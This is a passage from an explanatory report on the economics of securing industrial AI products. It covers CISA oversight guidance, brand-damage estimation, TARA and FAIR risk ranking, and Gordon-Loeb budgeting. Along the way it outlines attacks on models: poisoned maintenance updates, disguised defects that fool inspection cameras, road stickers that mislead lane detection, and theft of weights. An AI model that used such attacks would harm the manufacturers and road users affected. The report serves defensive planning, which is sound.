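Recorded incidents support the objection. Chigullapally and colleagues describe how the Stuxnet worm manipulated the controllers of uranium centrifuges and destroyed the machines, and how the Triton malware attacked industrial safety systems. In 2021, ransomware led to the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which disrupted fuel supplies on the US East Coast. Chigullapally and colleagues don't describe any of these incidents as an attack on a trained model. But plants had fewer models to attack at the time, so these cases are weak evidence of what attackers will do as plants use models for more decisions.

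Catalogues of AI threats still rely heavily on research. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, collected 93 threats, 55 from research papers and 38 from two incident databases. Even some of the attacks they classify as real may be demonstrations. Their examples of frequently attacked models include "Fisheye", apparently the Tesla wiper model that Tencent's researchers fooled.

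The objection is strongest for saboteurs and extortionists who have already entered a plant's network. It also applies to the casting supplier, who could fill a crack and paint over it, which would fool a human inspector too and requires no knowledge of the model. Likewise, a customer who wants a free bearing under warranty can attach the vibration sensor to a worn machine.

Attacking the model makes more sense when the attacker wants to reach many plants at once, because a poisoned maintenance model goes to every customer with the next update, while a manipulated controller affects one production line. Poisoning is also easier to deny. If a contractor's false repair records make the model's warnings less accurate, the maker may blame worn sensors or a change in production.

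### Keeping a model from acting alone

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises operators of critical infrastructure on using AI in these systems. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with other US agencies and partners from six other countries. The advice is voluntary, and much of it applies to any factory.

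CISA's main recommendation on control is to limit how far AI can act on a process without a person in the loop. Where a model only makes recommendations, as the maintenance service does, staff can review them through their usual change-approval procedure. Models that directly influence a process need more caution, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. For these, CISA suggests safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and points at which a person can intervene. If the model's performance falls below a set level, the plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. CISA adds that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

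It also recommends sending data out of the plant to the AI system instead of giving that system permanent access to the plant's network. An intruder who took over the maintenance service could then still send false warnings, but would have no open connection to the machines.

Human approval gives little protection against replayed readings if the person sees the same false data as the model. CISA therefore advises training staff to check a model's output against separate vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. Staff need to keep practising these skills, since people who rely on a model for years may forget how to run the equipment without it. False alarms make these checks harder, because they distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

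The guidance indicates what customers may start to demand from manufacturers. It tells operators to ask whether a product can work without a constant internet connection, and to specify when they can switch off its AI features. It also says vendors should disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice.

Nobody can approve every result from a camera that checks ten million castings a year, but a plant can check a random sample of the castings that the camera accepts. If the supplier in the earlier example disguised 2,000 bad castings among 200,000, X-raying one in a thousand accepted castings would have about an 87 per cent chance of catching at least one bad casting within a year. This assumes that the disguise doesn't also hide the defects from the X-ray.

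## How does an attack damage the maker's brand, and by how much?

Brand damage is the future profit a company loses because people trust it less. It doesn't include repairs, fines or compensation, which the company would have to pay even if every customer stayed loyal. For example, if an attacker disguises a cracked casting so that it gets past an inspection camera, this costs the camera's maker nothing at first. But if the casting later fails in a brake and investigators trace the error to the camera, even foundries that never received a disguised casting may stop trusting the camera.

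### From an attack to a loss in the accounts

An attack can harm the maker's reputation in at least four ways.

| What people learn | Who reacts | What they may do | Where the loss appears in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manipulated product failed | Buyers, regulators, investors | Buy elsewhere, order a recall, sue | Lower revenue, warranty costs, provisions for lawsuits |
| Customers' data leaked | Business customers, regulators, lenders | End contracts, investigate, charge more interest | Lower service revenue, fines, legal and interest costs |
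| A product that looks like the maker's failed, but was a poor imitation | Buyers who took it for the original | Complain, claim under warranty, warn others | Lower revenue, support and warranty costs |
| Someone stole the model | Business customers, insurers | Demand security audits, raise premiums | Administrative and insurance costs |

Accounting rules generally don't let a company record a brand it built itself as an asset, so its accounts have no line for damage to that brand. The damage is mixed in with other changes in revenue and costs. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with company filings and looks for consequences such as charges, recalls, lawsuits and investigations.

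Tesla shows how a public failure can lead to several of these reactions. After its robotaxis drove dangerously in public tests, shareholders sued the company for allegedly concealing safety risks, according to OECD's *Tesla and Elon Musk Sued Over Robotaxi AI Safety Risks* (2025). OECD's *US Court Upholds $243 Million Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) covers a separate case, over a crash that killed a young woman. Neither case involved an attack, but a manipulated car could cause similar harm. The $243 million is a legal cost and doesn't measure the brand damage, which would be the profit on cars that people didn't buy because they had heard about the crash.

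Other companies and governments can also restrict a product's sales. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies responses to AI incidents, including bans on selling particular AI products and financial penalties that market participants impose without going through a court. Lenders and auditors may react too. *The Effects of Cybersecurity Breach Disclosures on Analyst Forecast Measures* cites research finding that companies that had data breaches paid higher interest margins and audit fees and had fewer lenders.

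The theft of a model harms the brand only if people hear about it. Suing the thief usually makes the theft public, so the maker may lose some customers' trust while trying to recover its lost margin.

### Measuring the loss

For companies listed on a stock exchange, researchers mostly use event studies. These compare the share's actual return (its percentage change in price) with the return one would have expected without the event:

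abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return)

*α* is the share's usual daily return when the market doesn't move, and *β* measures how strongly the share follows the market. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) estimates both from about a year of daily returns, ending two days before the event. The researcher then adds up the abnormal returns over a short window, often three days.

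Suppose a listed camera maker is worth 2 billion euros, with an *α* of zero and a *β* of 1.2, and a newspaper reports that someone has manipulated its cameras.

| | Day before | Day of the report | Day after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market return | +0.5% | −1.5% | 0.0% | −1.0% |
| Expected return | +0.6% | −1.8% | 0.0% | −1.2% |
| Actual return | +0.5% | −3.0% | +0.1% | −2.4% |
| Abnormal return | −0.1% | −1.2% | +0.1% | −1.2% |

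The abnormal loss is 1.2 per cent of 2 billion, or 24 million euros. The shares fell by twice as much, but the general market accounts for half of that fall. The 24 million includes every cost investors expect. If they expect the recall and lawsuits to cost 15 million, brand damage accounts for at most 9 million.

An event study needs a date on which investors learned something new. It can't measure the damage from poor imitations that gradually reach the market, and it doesn't work for unlisted companies. If the invented inspection company is unlisted, it could use three other methods:

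- **Customer loss.** Suppose 5 per cent of its customers normally leave each year, but 12 per cent leave after a public failure. If customers are equally profitable, the extra 7 per cent cost it 700,000 euros of its 10 million yearly margin for each year they stay away.
- **Price premium.** This is the extra amount customers pay compared with an equally good product from an unknown maker. If the company has to cut its prices by 2 per cent on sales of 40 million, it loses 800,000 euros a year.
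- **Brand valuation.** The valuer can apply the relief-from-royalty method to the company's name instead of its model. At a royalty rate of 2 per cent, and with the same tax rate, discount rate and five-year life as before, the name is worth 2.0 million euros. If the attack reduces the rate a licensee would pay to 1.5 per cent, the name loses 500,000 euros in value.

Adding these three results together would count some of the same damage twice, because a fall in brand value is itself a forecast of lost customers and lower prices. All three methods also require an estimate of what would have happened without the attack, since some customers might have left anyway.

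### What share prices show

The combined results of 63 event studies of security breaches, covering 20,936 announcements, show that share prices fall after a breach. The size of the fall depends on the type of breach, its timing, the country and the size of the company.

Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, question how certain such results are. News of an attack can make several companies' shares move together and swing more than usual, which causes ordinary statistical tests to overstate the evidence. They studied 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. Shares fell by about 0.8 per cent over three days, much as in earlier research, but after correcting for both problems the researchers couldn't rule out chance.

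Data breaches were the only type of incident with a statistically significant effect, lowering market value by about 1.3 per cent. The median loss was $105 million, but a few very large companies raised the average to $1.9 billion. *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar fall of 1.1 per cent after breaches of customers' personal data. On that evidence, the listed camera maker would lose 22 to 26 million euros in market value if it leaked its customers' data, including all direct costs.

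Product recalls are a closer comparison for a manipulated product that fails in public. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024), in *Product Recall*, reviewed research on recalls and found share-price falls ranging from 0.24 to 17.36 per cent, though some studies found no significant effect and one found a gain of 6 per cent. No meta-analysis existed to reconcile these results. They may vary so much partly because a recall can signal poor quality but can also show that a company takes responsibility.

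Research on AI incidents is still sparse. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost proportionally more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than earlier ones. Accuracy failures did the most damage, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This ranking is relevant to inspection cameras because their main purpose is to give accurate verdicts, although the study covers services rather than industrial machines.

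*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger figure, an average loss of 21 per cent. It covers only five companies, so a single unusual case could account for much of the result. In *Mapping the unknown*, Alfi and Cone (2026) conclude that the full financial impact of AI incidents is unknown because nobody tracks them consistently.

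### Does the damage fade?

Share prices usually react only briefly to product recalls and hacks. Unsal, Hassan and Zirek (2017), in *Product recalls and security prices*, examined 1,460 US recalls and found significant losses around the announcement but not afterwards. Rivals' shares rose briefly. Tosun, in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, also found a short-lived reaction to companies' first publicly disclosed hacks, but found that the attacks affected company policies for up to five years.

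A brief stock market reaction can reflect lasting damage. If investors correctly judge on the first day that customers will stay away for three years, the share price falls at once and need not fall further. Only a rebound would suggest that they had overreacted. In the incidents that Maréchal and colleagues studied, abnormal returns settled around zero after a few days, without a rebound. But *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) found signs of overreaction to companies' first attacks. The average loss in that study was $309 million on the day of the report, and losses were larger when influential media covered the attack.

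Investors' guesses can be checked against company accounts. Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026), in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, studied 338 attacks on US companies, 114 of them manufacturers. They compared the companies' quarterly accounts for a year after each attack with those of similar companies that had not been attacked.

Data breaches raised companies' liabilities by about 13 per cent within three quarters, partly because the companies had to pay for repairs and new systems, but did not cause a lasting fall in operating profit. Profits should have fallen if many customers had left, so this is evidence against large brand losses from leaked data, at least in the first year. Customers with longer contracts may leave later.

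Ransomware reduced profits, most clearly two to three quarters after the attack. Mutallimov and colleagues attribute this mainly to halted operations rather than lost trust. Their finding matters to manufacturers, which suffered more ransomware attacks (61) than data breaches (47) in the sample.

Financial analysts also expect the effect to last longer than a few days. *The Effects of Cybersecurity Breach Disclosures on Analyst Forecast Measures* compares 352 companies that suffered breaches with 352 similar ones. Analysts lowered their earnings forecasts mainly in the first two years, and the effect weakened in the third. They did not significantly change their advice on whether to buy the shares.

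### Is brand damage the largest cost?

Bitkom's 2026 survey of German companies puts negative media coverage and damage to companies' image among customers and suppliers at 21.1 billion euros, or 10 per cent of the 211 billion total. The share was 7.6 per cent in 2024 and 5.5 per cent in 2025. The 2026 survey does not support the claim, often made by security companies and consultants, that brand damage is the greatest cost of an attack.

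| Type of loss in 2026 | Billion euros | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Sales lost to counterfeits | 38.9 | 18% |
| Failure, theft or damage of systems and operations | 36.5 | 17% |
| Investigations and replacement measures | 35.6 | 17% |
| Legal disputes | 34.9 | 17% |
| **Damage to reputation** | **21.1** | **10%** |
| Five smaller types together | 44.0 | 21% |

Brand damage would be the largest category only under a much broader definition. If it included sales lost to counterfeits and sales lost because a competitive advantage had gone, it would come to 78.2 billion euros, or 37 per cent of the total. But a customer who buys a copy because it is cheaper hasn't lost trust in the original.

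The same lost sale can also be counted twice. If a foundry buys a poor imitation, blames the original maker and stops ordering, a manager could report the loss under counterfeits, reputation or both. A threat model should count each lost sale once, under its main cause.

The analyst study also cites Fleury and Salva (2025), who found that cyberattacks reduce companies' value mainly by raising their costs rather than by damaging their reputation. This finding and the steady operating profits after data breaches make the general claim doubtful.

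An individual company can still lose more from brand damage than from the theft of its model. If the inspection company's extra lost customers stayed away for three years, it would lose 2.1 million euros, compared with 1.5 million in the earlier example of a competitor stealing its model.

Many of the more alarming figures come from companies that profit from concern about attacks:

- heise online's *Study* reports on a survey by Cohesity, which sells data security. Of the listed companies surveyed, 70 per cent had revised their financial forecasts after a serious attack and 68 per cent had noticed an effect on their share price. The survey counted only attacks with a measurable impact, so high percentages are unsurprising.
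- DiSabatino (2025), in *Cyberattacks lead to lower shareholder value*, reports a warning from Aon, which sells cyber insurance, about attacks that damage a company's reputation. Losses in that group say little about the average attack, because most attacks may not damage the victim's reputation at all.
- Comparitech, a website that reviews security products, found that companies which disclosed breaches in 2020 or later underperformed the market by 6.6 per cent. It used the technology-heavy NASDAQ index for comparison. That index has risen faster than the wider market for much of the past 15 years, so a randomly chosen company would also tend to lag behind it.

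Even ISS-Corporate's *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2026), which warns of lasting damage to share prices, acknowledges that earlier analyses relied largely on anecdotes.

### Consumer brands and component suppliers

Consumers can change brands quickly, so a loss of trust should reduce a consumer company's sales sooner. Kamiya and colleagues found that sales growth fell at large companies and retailers after attackers took personal financial information. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that the fall was more than 3 per cent on average and more than 5 per cent in retail. However, in the student thesis *Valuing Companies' Data Safety*, Ferrari found that customers reacted less negatively to breaches than investors did.

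Most drivers don't know who made the driver-assistance camera in their car. If someone manipulates it and the car crashes, the carmaker's name is in the headlines. The camera's supplier may then have to compensate the carmaker, which is a direct cost, and may lose the next contract, which is brand damage. In Bitkom's survey, 21 per cent of affected companies said that the harm had spread to other companies, for example by stopping a partner's production or damaging a client's reputation.

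A carmaker can't easily replace an approved camera in a car already in production. The supplier's sales may therefore hold steady for several years and fall only when the carmaker launches its next model, long after an event study has ended. The loss can then be large, because a supplier with five equally important customers loses a fifth of its business when one leaves. But those customers can send engineers to inspect the repair, while consumers must rely on news reports and advertising.

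Researchers can't yet say which effect is stronger. Astvansh and colleagues found that marketing research on recalls mostly covers passenger cars, food and consumer goods in the United States. Their list of open questions includes the relationship between a manufacturer and the supplier of a faulty component.

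## How are such different losses compared and ranked?

A company has to decide how to divide its security budget among preventing model theft, poisoned updates and leaks of customers' data. These losses are hard to compare because a poisoned update can injure people, a leak can end a contract, and a stolen model mostly costs the maker future sales. Analysts either rate each threat on a scale or estimate its average annual cost.

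### Rating scales: ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434 is an international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. Its method is called threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, divide it into six activities, after which the company decides what to do about each risk. For a driver-assistance camera, the analysis could run as follows:

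1. The analyst lists the assets and the property of each that needs protection, such as the integrity of lane detection. For each one, the analyst describes a damage scenario, such as a car steering into oncoming traffic.
2. The analyst identifies a threat scenario that could cause this damage. For example, someone could put false lane markings on the road.
3. The analyst rates the impact as severe, major, moderate or negligible in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy.
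4. The analyst works out the attack paths, the sequences of steps that would carry out the threat.
5. The analyst rates the attack feasibility of each path as high, medium, low or very low.
6. The analyst combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. The company chooses a treatment. Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, combine these steps with diagrams of attack paths. The options are to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (for instance with an insurer) or accept it.

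One way to rate an attack's feasibility is to add up points for five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment. The table uses the points from EVITA, a vehicle security research project, as Abouelnaga and Jakobs list them. The scores are illustrative, for attacks like the Berlin students' attack on Tesla's computer and Tencent's sticker attack.

| Factor | Opening the camera by a new method | Repeating that method once it is public | Placing stickers on the road |
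|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 10 | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **23** | **8** | **4** |
| Feasibility | Low | High | High |

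Publishing the method raises the feasibility of the theft from low to high, even though the camera hasn't changed. The maker therefore has to repeat the analysis for as long as the camera is in use.

If several paths lead to the same damage, the analyst uses the rating of the easiest one. Encrypting the weights on the camera won't lower the risk value of theft if an engineer can still copy them from a server.

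*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes how the standard's matrix combines the impact and feasibility ratings. Severe impact with high feasibility gives a risk value of 5, and the value falls as either rating falls. A value of 3 can result from moderate impact with high feasibility, major impact with medium feasibility, or severe impact with low feasibility.

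### Whose losses count?

ISO/SAE (2021) defines a damage scenario as an "adverse consequence involving a vehicle or vehicle function and affecting a road user". Its examples of road users are passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, motorists and vehicle owners, but not the manufacturer. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) also describes all four impact categories as consequences for road users.

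The financial category therefore doesn't cover the maker's losses. On EVITA's scale, a loss of about 1,000 euros to a road user counts as heavy. If a theft costs the maker 1.5 million euros but no driver loses anything, its impact is rated negligible.

Bühl points out in *Asset Identification and Impact Rating* that, in the standard's example matrix, a threat with negligible impact gets the same risk value however easy it is to carry out. The table shows what changes if the camera's maker adds a fifth category for its own losses and rates the theft of its model as major.

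| Damage | Impact on road users | Feasibility | Risk value | Risk value with the maker's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers steer a car into oncoming traffic | Severe | High | 5 | 5 |
| A thief copies the weights by a new method | Negligible | Low | 1 | 2 |
| A thief copies the weights by a published method | Negligible | High | 1 | 4 |

A company will normally accept a risk rated 1, so without the fifth category the analysis gives it no reason to pay for encrypting the weights. If a thief wants the weights to prepare an attack on drivers, however, the analysis still covers the theft, as one step in a path that leads to severe damage.

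The standard allows extra categories if the company can justify them. Bühl, who manages a TARA software product, advises companies to rate the maker's losses from the start and to fix the categories once for the whole company. If one analyst rates only harm to road users and another also rates the maker's losses, their results look equally sound but are not comparable.

Even with an added category, the standard covers production vehicles and their parts but excludes external systems such as back-end servers. A thief can take the weights and training data from the developers' servers without touching a vehicle, so the company needs a separate analysis for those servers.

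A new edition is unlikely to change this soon. In *Roadmap and development status*, Krzeszewski (2025) expected work on it to start in 2026 and take at least three years, with no change of scope. However, the group plans guidance on carrying out a TARA from a supplier's viewpoint, which might help camera makers.

Ratings are also subjective. Bühl considers impact the most subjective part of the method, because people who disagree about feasibility can at least argue about the time or equipment an attack needs. He recommends shared catalogues of damage scenarios, and cites research in which people without security expertise who used catalogues did about as well as experts who didn't. Catalogues make ratings more consistent, but a whole company can still underrate the same loss.

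According to Bühl, the factory standard IEC 62443-3-2 starts with the worst damage an attack could do to health and safety, property, information or business continuity. That list suits a casting camera better than one based on road users. Jbair and colleagues rate industrial assets by how critical they are and attacks by how likely they are, and tried their method on a small prototype production line. For attacks on trained models, Bitton and colleagues asked security experts to weigh attributes such as the attacker's access and the attack's performance, and turned the answers into severity scores. These scores help compare attacks but don't measure what a particular maker would lose.

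To set a budget for controls, the measures that reduce risk, a company needs to estimate its risks in money. A rating scale is not enough by itself, because a risk value of 4 is not twice as bad as a 2, and neither can be compared with the price of a control.

### FAIR and expected annual loss

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a widely used method for estimating cyber risk in money. The FAIR Institute defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss.

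The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025) splits loss frequency into how often attackers try and how susceptible the company is. If a rival makes one serious attempt to steal a model every ten years and succeeds half the time, the probability of theft is 5 per cent a year. The framework splits magnitude into primary loss, which the event itself causes, and secondary loss, which involves people outside the company, such as customers whose data leaked. It lists the loss of proprietary data as a type of loss, so model theft does not need its own category.

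In its simplest form, the calculation is:

expected annual loss = yearly probability × loss

The invented inspection company might rank three threats as follows.

| Event | Yearly probability | Loss, euros | Expected annual loss, euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poisoned update stops customers' production lines | 1% | 20 million | 200,000 |
| Customers' data leaks | 2% | 5 million | 100,000 |
| A competitor steals the model | 5% | 1.5 million | 75,000 |
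| **Total** | | | **375,000** |

The 1.5 million is the margin the company would lose to a competitor that saves 18 months of development. The other two losses already include damage to the brand. Theft is the most likely of the three events but ranks last because it would cost the least.

These averages don't show how uneven the losses are. If the three events are independent, none of them happens in 92 per cent of years. But over ten years there is almost a 10 per cent chance of at least one poisoned update, which would cost two years' margin. If that loss could bankrupt the company, the company should give poisoned updates more weight than the average suggests, or insure against them.

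FAIR analysts use ranges instead of single values. According to TechTarget, a computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks random values from the ranges and calculates the result each time. Suppose the company puts the probability of theft between 1 and 10 per cent and the loss between 0.5 and 5.0 million euros. For the poisoned update, it chooses 0.2 to 2 per cent and 5 to 50 million euros. If the simulation samples each range on a logarithmic scale, so that a value between 1 and 2 per cent is as likely as one between 2 and 4 per cent, theft is the larger risk in about 31 per cent of the draws. The poisoned update should probably stay above theft in the ranking, but the company can't be sure.

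### Which control is worth buying?

A control is worth buying if it reduces the expected annual loss by more than it costs. Suppose the inspection company can spend 60,000 euros a year on either protecting the weights or securing its updates.

| | Protecting the weights | Securing updates |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability without the control | 5% | 1% |
| Yearly probability with the control | 2% | 0.3% |
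| Reduction in expected annual loss | 45,000 euros | 140,000 euros |
| Yearly cost | 60,000 euros | 60,000 euros |
| **Net benefit** | **−15,000 euros** | **80,000 euros** |

Securing updates is clearly worthwhile, but protecting the weights costs more than it saves. That would change if theft cost three times as much, or 4.5 million euros, perhaps because several large contracts were due for renewal. Protecting the weights would then save 135,000 euros a year, a net benefit of 75,000 euros.

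The tripled loss also raises the expected annual loss from theft to 225,000 euros, which puts theft at the top of the ranking. A company that can afford only one control should still secure its updates, because that saves 5,000 euros more than protecting against theft. The best choice depends on how much expected loss a control removes, so the largest risk isn't always the best place to spend money.

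Protecting the weights breaks even when theft would cost 2.0 million euros. That figure is well within the earlier range of 0.5 to 5.0 million, so the company should try to narrow the range before deciding.

### How much to spend: the Gordon-Loeb model

In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much a company should spend on security in total. Let *v* be the probability of a breach without extra spending, *L* the loss it would cause, and *z* the extra spending. *S*(*z*, *v*) is the probability that remains after the company has spent *z*. The company chooses *z* to maximise:

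net benefit = (*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)) × *L* − *z*

It should keep spending until the next euro reduces the expected loss by exactly one euro. Where that point lies depends on how quickly spending reduces the probability. One of the two families of curves that Gordon and Loeb studied is:

*S*(*z*, *v*) = *v* ÷ (*αz* + 1)^*β*

Here *α* and *β* describe how effective the spending is. For both families, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss *vL*.

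For the inspection company, this gives a spending limit of about 28,000 euros a year for theft, 37,000 for data leaks and 74,000 for poisoned updates. The 60,000-euro control on updates is within its limit, but the control on the weights exceeds its own. If the loss from theft triples, the limit for theft rises to 83,000 euros, which is enough to cover the control on the weights. These limits agree with the earlier calculations, but a control that costs less than its limit can still waste money if it doesn't work.

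Spending shouldn't always rise with vulnerability. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes a fictional maker of household appliances that spends in steps of $1 million. A database worth $100 million with a 20 per cent chance of a breach receives $4 million. An equally valuable one with an 80 per cent chance receives only $3 million, because the example assumes that early spending there is far more effective and leaves little risk.

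The 37 per cent bound depends on the assumptions that the loss is fixed, that spending has diminishing returns, and that no amount of money brings the probability of the loss to exactly zero. Mathematicians later extended the bound to all curves on which each extra euro removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the euro before.

The bound fails for some other curves. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, starts with a threat that a company can remove completely by spending an amount *b*:

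*S*(*z*, *v*) = *v* × (1 − *z* ÷ *b*)^*k*, for *z* below *b*

The best level of spending can then be as high as ((*k* − 1) ÷ *k*)^(*k* − 1) of the expected loss, which approaches 50 per cent as *k* falls towards 2. Willemson shows that a slightly altered curve meets all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions and gives the same result. Without one condition on the curve's smoothness, *k* can fall towards 1 and the share approaches 100 per cent.

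Hardware protection can break the rule in a simpler way, because it can't always be bought in smaller amounts. Suppose a new chip costs the inspection company 60,000 euros a year and cuts the probability of theft from 5 to 0.5 per cent. The chip reduces the expected loss from theft by 67,500 euros, so it is worth buying even though it costs 80 per cent of the expected loss without it.

The model also leaves out how attackers respond. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs against gains, and finds that a company may be best off spending as much as the full potential loss. Small changes can make such an attacker go from full effort to none. In the earlier example, the rival that bribes an engineer expects a profit of 100,000 euros. A control that raised the rival's costs by slightly more than that would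 prevent the theft, if the rival calculated correctly and had no cheaper method.

Gordon and Loeb still defend the rule, and in a 2026 paper with Lei Zhou they recommend that cybersecurity budgets generally stay below 37 per cent of expected losses, according to the University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026). They acknowledge extreme uncertainty about the probability of a breach and advise companies to keep updating their estimates. The rule is a useful check on a sales pitch for an expensive control, but Willemson found no reason to assume that the two original families of curves describe any real threat. A manufacturer learns more by estimating what each available control would achieve than by applying the rule.

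### Comparing the example with real losses

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at a record $4.99 million. The average for industrial companies was $5.5 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million*. In Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, IBM found an industrial average of 7.02 million euros. The inspection company's figure of 5 million for a leak is therefore plausible, but it may be too high for a business with sales of only 40 million, because many of the companies in the study are probably much larger.

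IBM's report also gives an average of $6 million for model inversion attacks, which reconstruct training data. IBM's press release (2026) gives the same average for all breaches in which attackers used AI, mostly for impersonation and malware. The figure is therefore a poor basis for estimating the loss from a model that leaks its training data.

More than 20 per cent of the 602 organisations in the study reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. All 602 had suffered a breach, so this figure is not the yearly probability of such an attack. If one company in ten has a breach each year, 20 per cent of those would be only 2 per cent of all companies, and that would still include attacks on AI applications in which nobody copied a model. The most common causes were weaknesses in surrounding software and badly configured cloud services.

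The closest comparison for the poisoned update is the 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). The attack stopped production for five weeks from 1 September and affected about 5,000 businesses, according to the BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts*. On 23 September, JLR extended the pause to 1 October to give suppliers and staff some certainty while it planned a phased restart (*Statement on Cyber Incident*, 2025).

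The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit group that assesses major incidents, estimated the damage to the UK at £1.9 billion. ITPro reports a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, not counting any ransom. The estimate includes lost production, the response to the attack, rebuilding computer systems and losses at suppliers. The centre made it before JLR had fully recovered, so the final cost may differ.

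JLR itself was expected to bear more than half of the damage, according to City AM's *£1.9bn price tag makes JLR Britain’s most expensive cyber attack*. That is at least £27 million for each day of the stoppage. A poisoned update that stopped a carmaker of JLR's size for a day could therefore do more damage than the 20 million euros in the example.

The inspection company's customers are smaller, and a foundry can switch off a faulty camera and inspect castings by hand. The camera maker's contracts determine how much of the damage it would have to pay for. JLR's case supports ranking a stoppage above theft by size of loss, but a single incident is not enough to estimate a yearly probability, and the reports did not describe it as an attack on a trained model.

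A company that counts only its own losses, as the inspection company does, will spend too little from the point of view of its customers and suppliers. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of the Gordon-Loeb model that adds other businesses' losses to *L*, which raises the amount worth spending.

### Missing data and linked losses

Nobody publishes a reliable yearly rate of model theft. In *Modelling cyber risk*, Rohan Amin, then head of information security at JP Morgan, called estimates of a bank's loss from a particular attack "at best, a guess". That objection applies even more strongly to an estimated 5 per cent chance of losing a casting model.

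Supporters of FAIR can reply that rating scales also involve guesses. An analyst who rates the likelihood of a theft as "low" has guessed it without giving a number that colleagues can check. This is a good reason to write the number down, even though it may still be wrong.

A more practical response is to calculate how often an attack would have to happen for the control against it to pay for itself. Protecting the weights cuts the probability of theft by 60 per cent, so at a loss of 1.5 million euros it pays for itself if theft would otherwise happen more than once in 15 years. Securing updates cuts the probability of a poisoned update by 70 per cent and pays for itself if one would otherwise happen more than once in about 230 years. The company only needs to judge whether each rate is above its threshold. It can be fairly confident about securing updates, because the control would still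 pay for itself if the true probability were half the estimated 1 per cent a year.

The calculations also treat the three events as separate, but one intruder on the developers' servers could steal the weights, leak customers' data and tamper with an update. Some ransomware attackers already use more than one kind of pressure at once. IBM reports that attackers exploited the victim's reputation in 41 per cent of ransomware incidents, employee data in 35 per cent and intellectual property in 31 per cent, which adds up to more than 100 per cent.

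If the events are independent, all three will happen in the same year about once in 100,000 years. If every intruder who poisons an update also does the other two things, the company faces a 1 per cent chance each year of losing 26.5 million euros. The expected annual loss is 375,000 euros in both cases, as long as the three separate probabilities don't change, so the average doesn't show the danger of combined losses. Attacks can also cluster in time, for example after someone publishes a new method. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) adapts the spending model to account for this, since the original treats the probability as constant.

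When losses are linked, one control can reduce several of them, which makes it more valuable. Suppose stricter access to the developers' servers cuts the yearly probability of theft from 5 to 4 per cent, of a poisoned update from 1 to 0.7 per cent and of a leak from 2 to 1.5 per cent. The expected yearly savings are 15,000, 60,000 and 25,000 euros respectively, or 100,000 in total. An analyst who counted only the reduction in theft would reject the control if it cost more than 15,000 euros a year.

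False precision is a problem for both methods. A figure of 75,000 euros looks exact, although the ranges in the Monte Carlo example allow anything from 5,000 to 500,000. Simulating thousands of years doesn't help if the ranges are guesses. Analysts can reduce the problem by rounding, showing the range and naming the estimate that would change the decision. A risk value of 3 looks less exact, but it can be just as uncertain, and the reader can't see how uncertain it is.

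Money is a poor measure of injuries. A maker of driver-assistance cameras that relied only on expected annual loss could decide to accept the risk of crashes because compensating victims would cost less than preventing them. It should therefore use the standard's safety ratings to set a minimum level of protection for road users, whatever the cost, and use expected annual loss to allocate the rest of its budget.

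## What does the law protect once a model has been copied?

If someone copies a model, its maker may be able to stop sales of the copy and recover part of the loss in court. No single legal right covers a whole industrial AI product, so the outcome depends on what the copier took and how they took it. Companies turn to trade-secret lawsuits partly because AI technologies have few other protections, according to lawyers in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

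| Right | What it can cover in an inspection camera | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
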